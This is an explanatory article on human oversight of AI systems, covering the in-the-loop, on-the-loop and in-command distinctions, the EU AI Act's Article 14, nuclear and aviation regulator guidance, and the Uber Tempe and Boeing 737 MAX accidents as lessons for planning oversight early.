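# Human Oversight of AI Systems from the First Design Stage, and the Risks of Human–AI Interaction

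## What human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system while it is in use and intervening where necessary to reduce risk. A radiologist who checks an image-reading program's marks on a scan may be doing this, and so may a bank analyst who reviews payments blocked by fraud software. A person becomes an overseer only when an organisation gives them the duty to monitor the system and the information and authority to act. The EU's AI Act requires such overseers for high-risk AI systems. Aviation and nuclear power have dealt with similar questions about older automation for decades.

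*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity "with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law indicates they should.

Under the definition, oversight must be deliberate, so the organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give the role a place in its structure. A nurse who happens to notice an odd result has done something useful, but this is not deliberate oversight because the hospital could not have counted on it. The definition also allows the role to be shared among several people, as it often is. For example, one person watches single outputs, an expert takes the borderline cases, and developers study the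 system's behaviour over months. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through the case of an AI tool that scores job interviews, they found that having two formally designated overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to halting the system or ordering its retraining.

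Human oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a log of completed checks is not enough evidence that it works. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to notice that an output is bad even though the AI gives no sign of a problem. In synergy, people rely on the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

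### An example: bleeding in head scans

One case that Gaube and colleagues work through is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. In an example with invented figures, a hospital with such a tool takes 200 head scans a day, and 20 of them show a bleed. The AI flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 180.

| One day (illustrative figures) | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
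| AI flags the scan | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| AI clears the scan | 2 | 162 | 164 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The tool is right about 180 scans and wrong about 20, but the errors differ in their consequences and in how hard they are to find. A false alarm takes up a radiologist's time and, if nobody catches it, may lead to unnecessary treatment. A missed bleed can delay surgery. False alarms are easier to find because they make up half of the 36 scans that the AI flagged. To find the two missed bleeds, somebody has to check the 164 scans that the AI cleared.

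### The task and the layer above it

Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer is everything used to do the job, which in this example is finding and reporting bleeds. It includes the AI tool, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT. The oversight layer is everything that monitors that job and can change it. It includes the overseers, software that helps them (such as an audit log or an alert when flag rates jump), and organisational matters such as how much time the hospital sets aside for checking.

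The layers consist of roles, and one person can hold a role in each. A radiologist who uses the tool to read a scan is working in the task layer. If the same radiologist notices that the tool has marked a harmless calcification as blood and removes the finding from the report, they are acting as an overseer. Oversight follows a loop: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor again to see the effect.

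The speed of that loop depends on who runs it. In *real-time oversight*, a person watches individual outputs and can correct or stop one before it does harm, as the radiologist does. In *systemic oversight*, people review results in aggregate. Senior radiologists and safety staff, for example, check weeks of results for error patterns that no single case reveals, and they can have the model retrained, change the protocol or suspend the tool. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining, and a regulator can withdraw a certificate.

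Dividing oversight into layers is useful because one layer can catch some failures that another would miss. Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and the tool starts to miss four bleeds a day instead of two (again, invented figures). A radiologist on a single shift would have little chance of noticing, but a monthly audit that compared the tool's output with patients' final diagnoses could reveal the change. Oversight of the automated insulin pump, another case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, is also layered, but on a different timescale. The patient or a parent checks glucose readings several times an hour and can switch the automation off, while clinicians review the accumulated data about once a quarter.

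### In command, in the loop, on the loop

In 2019, an expert group advising the EU presented together three phrases that describe people's role in relation to an AI system's decisions. The phrases have since spread widely.

*Human-in-command* concerns whether to use the system at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the expert group's version as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and to decide when and how to use it, which can include leaving it switched off. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a public authority that uses AI to prioritise inspections. Officials set the purpose and the rules, audit the results and can suspend the system, but they do not review each ranking.

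In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person approves the AI's decisions, or the key ones, before they take effect. In the portal's example of an application for social benefits, the AI extracts data from the documents, checks it against other records and drafts a decision, which an employee validates and signs. But the expert group wrote, in a text that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

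*Human-on-the-loop* means that the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. For example, a bank's fraud system blocks suspicious payments immediately, and an analyst can review a block and reverse it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the last two more sharply with a causal test. A person is in the loop if there would be no output unless they acted, and on the loop if the output would go ahead anyway. The two arrangements can look nearly identical on a screen, but when the person is distracted, a process that needs approval stops, while one that runs unless they object continues. The test applies to each decision separately. A car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route, which the driver can override. That driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes.

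The imaginary hospital could use any of the three. If no report leaves the department until a radiologist has signed it, the radiologist is in the loop. If the tool reorders the reading queue by itself and a radiologist can move scans back up, the radiologist is on the loop. If the clinical director rules that the tool must not process scans from patients who have just had brain surgery, the director is in command.

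Sources disagree about whether having a human in the loop counts as oversight. The expert group treated it as one way of providing oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person whose approval the process needs is, in that role, part of the process, while oversight always means correcting the process from outside. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without judging anything is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it, and they suggest adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level. Their view seems right, and it still allows human-in-the-loop arrangements to be described as a form of oversight. An approval step can provide real oversight if the person approving has the duty and the means to catch the AI's errors, but the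 presence of the step does not show that they have both.

Some of the confusion comes from the history of the term "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three separate fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human responses become training data. Only the first two uses have much to do with oversight.

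### Development work and automatic safeguards

Before anyone uses an AI system, people choose and label its training data, rate its answers and test it. All of this affects safety, and some writers call it oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, accepts that oversight can happen before deployment. But its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on supervision of live systems, on the ground that this is when a person can still step in before an output takes effect. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws a similar line. On her reading of the AI Act, oversight takes place during use, and design decisions support it. Testing the head-scan tool on ten thousand old scans is therefore development work. Overseers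 can learn from the test which errors to expect, but it cannot catch a bleed that the tool later misses in use.

Automatic safeguards also fall outside oversight. They operate while the system is in use, but no person intervenes. A car's emergency braking, for example, acts too fast for a driver to correct it in the moment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a fuel injection system, which engineers keep safe by programming strict limits into it. Such limits can replace people only where designers can specify every relevant situation in advance. Designers can do this for a fuel injector, but for a tool that reads head scans of any patient who arrives at an emergency department, they can specify only some failures, such as a scan too blurred to process.

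The terminology in the literature differs from that used here. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational action before or during use, and "oversight" for governance or for review after the event. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, much of this "control" is real-time oversight or an automatic safeguard, and much of this "oversight" is systemic or compliance oversight.

### Hazards, and why watching ranks low among the remedies

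In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a state of the whole system, people included, that can lead to harm. In the hospital, one hazard is that a scan showing a fresh bleed is in the cleared pile and no doctor looks at it in time. That state includes the AI's error, the length of the queue and the habits of the staff. A *risk control* is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, and human oversight is one such measure. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the controls have been applied. It is rarely zero, and how much of it to accept is a separate decision. Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

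Engineers prefer some risk controls to others. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, apply a ranking from occupational safety to AI and automation. The ranking puts eliminating the hazard by design first, followed by substituting another method, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures and training, and finally protective equipment for individuals. Johnsen and Park cite a systematic empirical study from 2022 in support of this order. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures* reproduces a similar list from the US military's system safety standard, which starts with eliminating the hazard, then altering the design to reduce it, then adding engineered safety features, and puts procedures and training last.

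Roughly following this ranking, the hospital would first consider removing the hazard that led to the misplaced scan. Radiologists could read every scan in order of arrival and run the tool afterwards as a second check, so that an AI "clear" never delays anyone, but this would give up most of the speed the tool was meant to bring. Failing that, the hospital could reduce the hazard through engineering, with software that rejects blurred scans and a timer that moves any unread scan to the top of the queue after an hour. It would rely on people last, by asking a radiologist to recheck the scans the tool had cleared.

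People are put last because their attention is unreliable in a well-understood way. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His laboratory studies, and many after them, showed that people detect fewer brief targets the longer they watch. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review two explanations: watchers may get worse at telling a target from the background, or they may grow more reluctant to report one.

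Unlike a blip on a radar screen, a head scan stays in view until the reader moves on, so the laboratory figures do not carry over directly. Still, Klein and Feltmate name radiology among the fields where such lapses matter, and going through 82 scans for each missed bleed is much closer to Mackworth's task than to ordinary diagnosis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also makes the reader more likely to skim scans that the AI has already cleared.

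Human oversight should deal with the risk that remains after higher-ranked controls have been applied, and should not replace those controls. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go live until that is fixed. The checklist gives no number for "frequent". The AI in the imaginary hospital is wrong on one scan in ten, every day, so the hospital must at least ask before launch whether that counts as frequent. The military standard was even stricter about the worst hazards. An older wording, preserved in AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, did not allow a warning or other written advisory to be the only control for them without a specific waiver.

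Some forms of oversight rank higher than others. Johnsen and Park count alarms and at-a-glance displays as engineering controls, so a hospital can rely less on its radiologists' attention by building them better tools. Systemic overseers can use controls that rank higher still. A radiologist who catches a bleed the AI missed helps one patient but leaves the hazard in place. If a safety officer notices that the misses cluster in scans from one machine, and stops the AI from reading that machine's scans, this removes that source of error for every later patient.

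## Why oversight is planned at the start and not added late

An overseer depends on information, controls and time that other people provided earlier. A radiologist can recheck a scan that the AI cleared only if the software still displays it, the rota leaves time for checking, and the department lets radiologists overrule the tool. Regulators in several fields therefore ask developers to plan for oversight while designing the system. They differ over how early, and outside EU law most of what they have published is advice.

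### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be "designed and developed" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026). The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. This matches where safety engineers place oversight in their ranking of risk controls.

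The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, which develops the AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must identify the oversight measures, build them in where technically feasible, and specify any that the deployer should carry out. The maker of the imaginary head-scan tool might build in a log of every scan the tool clears and a button that removes an AI finding from the report. It might also specify that the hospital assign a radiologist to recheck cleared scans, which the maker cannot do for the hospital. Depending on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, the system may need built-in measures, deployer measures, or both.

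Article 14 also requires the system to be provided in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate, to understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two people must also verify each match. *Recital 73*, one of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override.

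The Act requires oversight measures to be in place by the day the system goes on the market. A provider who added them all in the last month before launch would meet that deadline, provided the result worked. The words "designed and developed" suggest earlier work, but the Act does not say that planning must begin when the system is first conceived, so the case for starting that early has to rest on engineering reasons.

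The obligations will apply later than first planned. *Article 14*, in the online collection AI Act Documents, gives 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) as the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The head-scan tool, as a medical device, would probably belong to the second group.

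One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay in November 2025 was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements. A team that settled its logs and displays in 2025 had to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" meant. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a guide to putting Article 14 into practice, but the guide is based on the June 2024 text of the Act.

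### What nuclear and aviation regulators recommend

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, but it covers oversight in more detail than Article 14 does. They call it good practice to describe an AI system's intended use thoroughly enough to support later design decisions. The description may cover which functions go to the AI and which to people, what new jobs the AI creates, how people interact with it, and whether they can intervene.

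When designers give a function to a machine, they usually also give a person the job of monitoring it, which is easy to overlook in a project plan. The regulators ask for "sufficient regard" to this monitoring job, and they think this is especially important for AI because nobody yet knows how to identify an AI's faults reliably. They also want developers to work out how control passes from the AI to a person, and when and how it returns to the AI. They ask for careful thought about people's performance before the system is introduced, and for attention to complacency throughout its life.

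The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then commissioned two reports from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) divides the life of an AI system into a design phase and a running phase. It puts human factors work in the design phase, alongside choosing the training data and designing the model. That work includes deciding who does what, analysing the tasks and roles, and working out the user interface and training needs. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) lists human oversight among the common principles for trustworthy AI and warns that following such principles should not be "a bolt-on activity at the end".

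ONR reached a similar view after working through two practical cases with nuclear companies, one on inspecting welds and one on sorting radioactive waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which is not a formal regulatory position, recommends that human involvement "be built into the system's design", with clear roles and decision limits for people and AI. A similar ONR exercise in 2023 found that an AI system needs a separate hazard analysis for each way an operator might deploy it.

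The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposal NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI, including human factors, for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It grew out of a 2024 concept paper in which EASA had applicants start by listing the people who would work with the system, describing the operation and the division of tasks, and classifying the system by how much it does on its own. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Such proposals are not binding until the resulting rules are adopted.

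The agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it looks because their work is not fully independent. ONR helped write the 2024 paper, commissioned both Adelard reports and ran the sandbox, and Adelard quotes the 2024 paper at length. None of the nuclear documents compares projects that planned oversight early with projects that added it late. They rely on expert judgment, so the reasons behind that judgment need checking.

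### The argument for planning early

The case for early planning can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer can reduce risk only if they have information, time, authority, skill and a safe state to fall back on.
2. Early decisions about architecture, logging, timing, interfaces and staffing largely determine whether the overseer will have these things.
3. Changing those decisions later costs much more than getting them right at first, or is impossible.
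4. So people should plan oversight when they first conceive the system.

For real-time oversight, the list of what an overseer needs is hard to dispute. Adelard argues that supervision works only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. In its account of how people handle errors, an operator first suspects that something is wrong, which takes information and experience. They then confirm the error, which takes time and some way of questioning the output. Next, they bring it under control so that it does no more harm, which takes authority and a safe state to put the system in. Correcting the underlying fault may come much later and fall to someone else.

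Skill is the most demanding requirement. Adelard suggests that operators who take responsibility for an AI's output need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves or with conventional tools. An organisation that introduces AI to employ less skilled people will have trouble meeting this requirement. Keeping its experts may not be enough either, because ONR warns that reliance on AI could erode their skills and awareness over the years.

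A *safe state* is a condition in which the system does no harm, and what counts as one depends on the application. For a face-recognition door lock, Adelard suggests that designers can bias the system towards refusing entry. For the head-scan tool, switching it off and reading every scan in order of arrival is safe only if the hospital has enough radiologists. Suppose a radiologist can read 40 head scans in a shift, and the hospital cut its cover from five shifts a day to two when it bought the tool (illustrative figures). With the tool off, the department could read only 80 of the day's 200 scans, and the delay would put the other 120 patients at risk.

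The list of what an overseer needs is different for slower kinds of oversight. A safety officer who audits a month of results has plenty of time and does not need an emergency stop, but depends heavily on good records. Planners therefore have to decide which kind of oversight they mean before they can judge whether the overseer's needs are met.

### Which early decisions are hard to undo

Early decisions shape what overseers can do, though some limit them much more than others. The following is a rough account of how this applies to the imaginary hospital.

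| Decision | What it settles for the overseer | Changing it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: does each report wait for a signature? | Whether anyone can catch an error before it takes effect | Slow, because reporting software and working routines must change |
| Logging: does the tool record cleared scans, scanner and model version? | Whether an audit can find missed bleeds | Easy for future scans, impossible for past ones |
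| Timing: how soon does an AI "clear" move a scan down the queue? | How long a radiologist has to notice | Often a software setting |
| Interface: can the reader see what the tool examined? | Whether a wrong output looks wrong | Moderate if the model already supplies the data |
| Staffing: who rechecks cleared scans, and when? | Skill and time | Slow if the hospital has let radiologists go |

Logging is the clearest example of a decision that nobody can reverse. If the tool stores only the scans it flags, auditors cannot later establish what it missed in its first year, or whether the misses came from one scanner. Adelard recommends that systems keep logs and records of recent transactions, let users trace results to the dataset behind them, and let users return to an earlier trusted state, all of which depend on data saved in advance.

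A project can unintentionally rule out human checking by requiring a system to work faster than people can verify its outputs. The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC charts AI uses by autonomy and by the consequences of failure, and notes that at the more autonomous end people may be unable to verify an output within a reasonable time. Someone who chooses that level of autonomy for speed also gives up a human check on each output, and improving the display later will not restore it.

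The business case can matter more than any technical choice. In the weld-inspection project that ONR examined, the AI would sort X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "with unacceptable defect". A qualified radiographer would review every image with a defect that called for action, but look at the cleared ones only periodically. As in the imaginary hospital, defects the AI misses end up in the cleared group. The labour saving comes from not reading the cleared images, so a later decision to read them all would eliminate that saving. It is much easier to discuss how many to read before the budget depends on the saving.

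In the same project, ONR points out that false alarms create extra work while misses create safety risks, and that developers need to settle the balance between them when they define what the system must do. A more sensitive head-scan tool would leave fewer bleeds among the cleared scans but send more healthy patients' scans for urgent reading, which would change the overseer's job as much as any display does.

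Many other changes can wait until after launch. A hospital can rewrite its instructions, move an alert on the screen or retrain its staff then, and will probably do so better once it has watched people use the tool. The premise about early decisions applies strongly to architecture, records and the business case, but only weakly to interface details.

### What late changes cost

Engineers often defend early planning with the rule of thumb that an error costs ten or a hundred times more to fix late than early. Two studies report very different results.

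In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), Jonette Stecklein and colleagues at NASA estimated how the cost of repairing an error in a project's requirements depends on when people find it. They used three methods: adding up costs from the bottom, breaking down the total costs of projects, and working through a hypothetical project from the top. They considered systems of hardware and software such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They estimated that a repair costing 1 unit during the requirements phase would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

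The direction is consistent, but the last range is too wide to help a planner much, since a factor of 29 and a factor of 1,500 would justify very different amounts of early work. The figures also come partly from a hypothetical project, so they are partly careful estimates by experienced engineers.

Tim Menzies and colleagues, in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), looked for the effect in the records of 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log the time they spend on each defect and the phases in which it was introduced and removed. The researchers could compare the effort of fixing an issue soon after it arose with the effort of fixing it later. They found no consistent or substantial increase, and concluded that the effect may occur only intermittently, in certain kinds of project, and should not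 be treated as a general law.

These results can both be right. A satellite in orbit is hard to reach, and changing an aircraft's hardware means making and testing parts again, while a software team can often fix an error by editing a file. The teams that Menzies and colleagues studied were also unusually methodical, which may have limited the effort their late fixes took. The effort that developers log also leaves out costs outside development, such as retraining users, renewing a certificate or compensating someone harmed by the error.

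Neither study covers human factors, so neither measured the cost of discovering after launch that an operator has too little time, that an overseer lacks authority or that a hospital has too few radiologists. A missing oversight provision is arguably a requirements error in the NASA study's sense, but applying its multipliers to a rota or a display would be guesswork.

AI does not fit neatly into either picture. It is software, but Adelard reports that developers cannot predict how a change to the training data or process will alter a model's behaviour. Even presenting the same data in a different order can make a significant difference. Correcting one error can therefore introduce others, and Adelard expects almost any such change to require complete revalidation of the trained model. ONR is less strict, and says that not every change requires complete revalidation, so operators should define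 in advance how they will judge which ones do. Either way, an oversight feature that requires a new model, such as an output showing where the tool detected blood, is likely to be expensive to add late, while one outside the model, such as a timer on unread scans, may be cheap to add at any point.

The premise about cost is therefore weaker than commonly thought. It is well supported for physical and certified systems, plausible for anything that requires retraining a model or rehiring staff, and doubtful for ordinary software around the model. In the case of oversight, its best support may instead be that people often learn a human safeguard does not work only after it has failed and someone may have died.

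### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
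|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensors detect her, and the software reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It again treats her as unknown, and plans to steer around her |
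| 1.2 | It finds that steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on emergency action begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow gently and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's earlier track, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms and needless hard braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

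The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The design therefore left some chance of a human rescue, but made it depend on one person watching an uneventful road for hours, a kind of task that people have been known to do badly since Mackworth's radar studies.

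Uber had removed other protections. It cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was in control. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 runs and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had given up an engineered safeguard and relied on a person's attention, which ranks lower among risk controls. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors.

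Uber's response to the crash shows that oversight can sometimes be improved late. The company removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's braking active, put two people back in each car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It was testing on public roads again within nine months, by December 2018. All of these changes were technically feasible in 2017, but Uber did not make them then because nobody there had asked persistently enough whether the operator could do what the design required.

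### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, a function that automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

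Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation in its safety assessment and had assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting movement and counter it with the controls, the trim switches or an existing emergency procedure. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, Boeing assumed a response time of four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

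The NTSB examined those assumptions in a separate report in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses by simulating the stabiliser's movement, but not the faulty sensor reading that would cause this in flight. A false reading from that sensor also sets off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews in the accidents had to find the important problem among these signals, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash.

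The pilots' performance varied, as one would expect when a safeguard has no support. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also followed the right procedure and cut the power, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand and return to a safe state.

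MCAS was conventional automation. Engineers had written its rules and could state exactly what it would do with a given sensor reading, which nobody can do for a neural network that reads head scans. They could also fix it by adding rules. The revised version compares two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators still grounded the aircraft for about 20 months before the US authorities cleared it to fly again.

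With AI, too, a guess about how people will behave can become part of the safety case. Assuming that "a pilot will respond within four seconds" or "a radiologist will notice a bleed that the AI missed" lets designers assign a lower risk to a machine failure, but the assumption can be false even when no component is faulty. A realistic test has to present the failure along with everything else the person would be facing at the time.

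AI probably makes such guesses harder to get right. A runaway stabiliser at least produces symptoms, whereas Adelard points out that a wrong but highly plausible AI output may produce none that an observer could detect. However, many people who oversee AI have minutes or hours to respond, while the pilots had seconds. Two notorious accidents, picked in hindsight, also cannot be used to estimate how often late or careless planning of oversight leads to harm, though they do show how it can happen in organisations with ample engineering talent.

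### When the uses are not known in advance

The European Commission text of the Act limits the duty to plan oversight to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so developers don't have to plan for uses and failures that nobody can foresee. Some indirect effects become foreseeable once someone looks for them. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbines. The system seems remote from reactor safety, but if the turbines then trip more often, the reactor also shuts down more often, which puts needless strain on its protection systems.

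For effects that remain unforeseen, designers can restrict how the AI is used or plan to adjust its controls later. The first option allows the AI to work only in conditions that its developers have tested. Adelard notes that this sacrifices some of the benefit of using AI, and that designers cannot yet rely heavily on software to recognise unfamiliar inputs. For the second option, ONR recommends starting with strict controls, learning from trials and early operation, relaxing the controls that prove unnecessary, and designing the system from the outset with enough flexibility to allow this. An operator that wants to use the AI for something new has to reassess the safety case.

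The objection is stronger for general-purpose models. A company may train a large language model years before a hospital decides to build a reporting tool on it, and the people who train it cannot plan the radiologist's role. For these models, "from the start" has to mean the start of each system that uses the model. The hospital's supplier can still decide at that stage whether a doctor signs each report, what the tool records and how to switch it off.

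But even at the start, the supplier does not control some of the decisions that matter to overseers. It did not choose the training data and may not be able to inspect them, and the model's developer may change the model without asking. ONR expects disputes over intellectual property when buyers ask outside vendors for evidence about their AI, and advises organisations to consider accountability and the handling of updates early in their dealings with suppliers. The supplier can insist on a fixed version of the model and on notice of changes, or choose another model. If no developer offers acceptable terms, early planning has still shown that the product should not go ahead in that form.

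ONR also found that narrow systems, trained on labelled examples to do one task, are easier to check than general-purpose generative AI. A person can check a defect marked by a narrow system against the X-ray image. A free-text report on a head scan might contain wrong findings, emphasise the wrong things or leave something out, and the overseer has to look for all of these.

### Plans that give false assurance

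An early plan can also do harm. Once a document states that a radiologist will check the AI's output, managers may treat the risk as dealt with and stop looking for better controls. The radiologist then serves mainly to take the blame. Adelard uses the term "liability sink" for people whom organisations put in the loop for this purpose, while expecting them to resolve AI problems they may be unable to explain or even identify. Adelard's route map adds that some failures will be opaque to any operator, so a safety case cannot assume that the operator will intervene.

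Boeing's experience supports this objection. The company considered how pilots would respond before the aircraft entered service, and it kept the same assumption in the finished design. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A judgment about whether pilots can manage a small movement may not hold for one four times as large. An early plan that nobody revisits after such a change may be worse than no plan, because it discourages people from asking the question again.

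A plan is less likely to mislead if it consists of claims that a trial could prove wrong. The hospital might write that one radiologist will recheck the 164 cleared scans each day at 30 seconds a scan, 82 minutes in total, and will find at least one of the two missed bleeds on a typical day (illustrative figures). The hospital can test both the time and the result before it signs the contract or changes the rota. It should also list the events that would require it to repeat the tests, such as a new scanner or a new version of the model.

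The hospital must also be willing to change or drop the plan if it doesn't work. If radiologists in the trial need three minutes a scan, the recheck takes more than eight hours a day and most of the expected saving disappears. The hospital could then give the tool a smaller role, for instance as a second reader after the radiologist. It could also decide not to buy the tool. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC leave room for that choice when they say that AI may complicate an otherwise straightforward system. Both choices are still easy at this stage because no one has yet reorganised the department around the tool.

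## How people and AI systems go wrong together

Before launching an AI tool, a hospital can test whether its radiologists find the bleeds that the tool misses, but the result may not hold for long. After a year with an accurate tool, radiologists may read scans differently from colleagues who started using it last week, and the tool may have changed too. Many oversight failures come from the way people and AI influence each other, so testing either alone would not reveal them. Psychologists described most of this problem in factories and cockpits long before hospitals used AI.

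### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a person stands by.

Bainbridge describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. But designers make errors too, and these can become a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little thought about the support people will need. People usually still have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

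Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the controller may perform like the novice. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but is likely to have neither.

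The operator also has to understand how the process behaves, which people learn by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. The operator must also know the plant's current state. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time for this and acts on minimal information.

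Monitoring is no easier, because people's attention lapses, as Mackworth found. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

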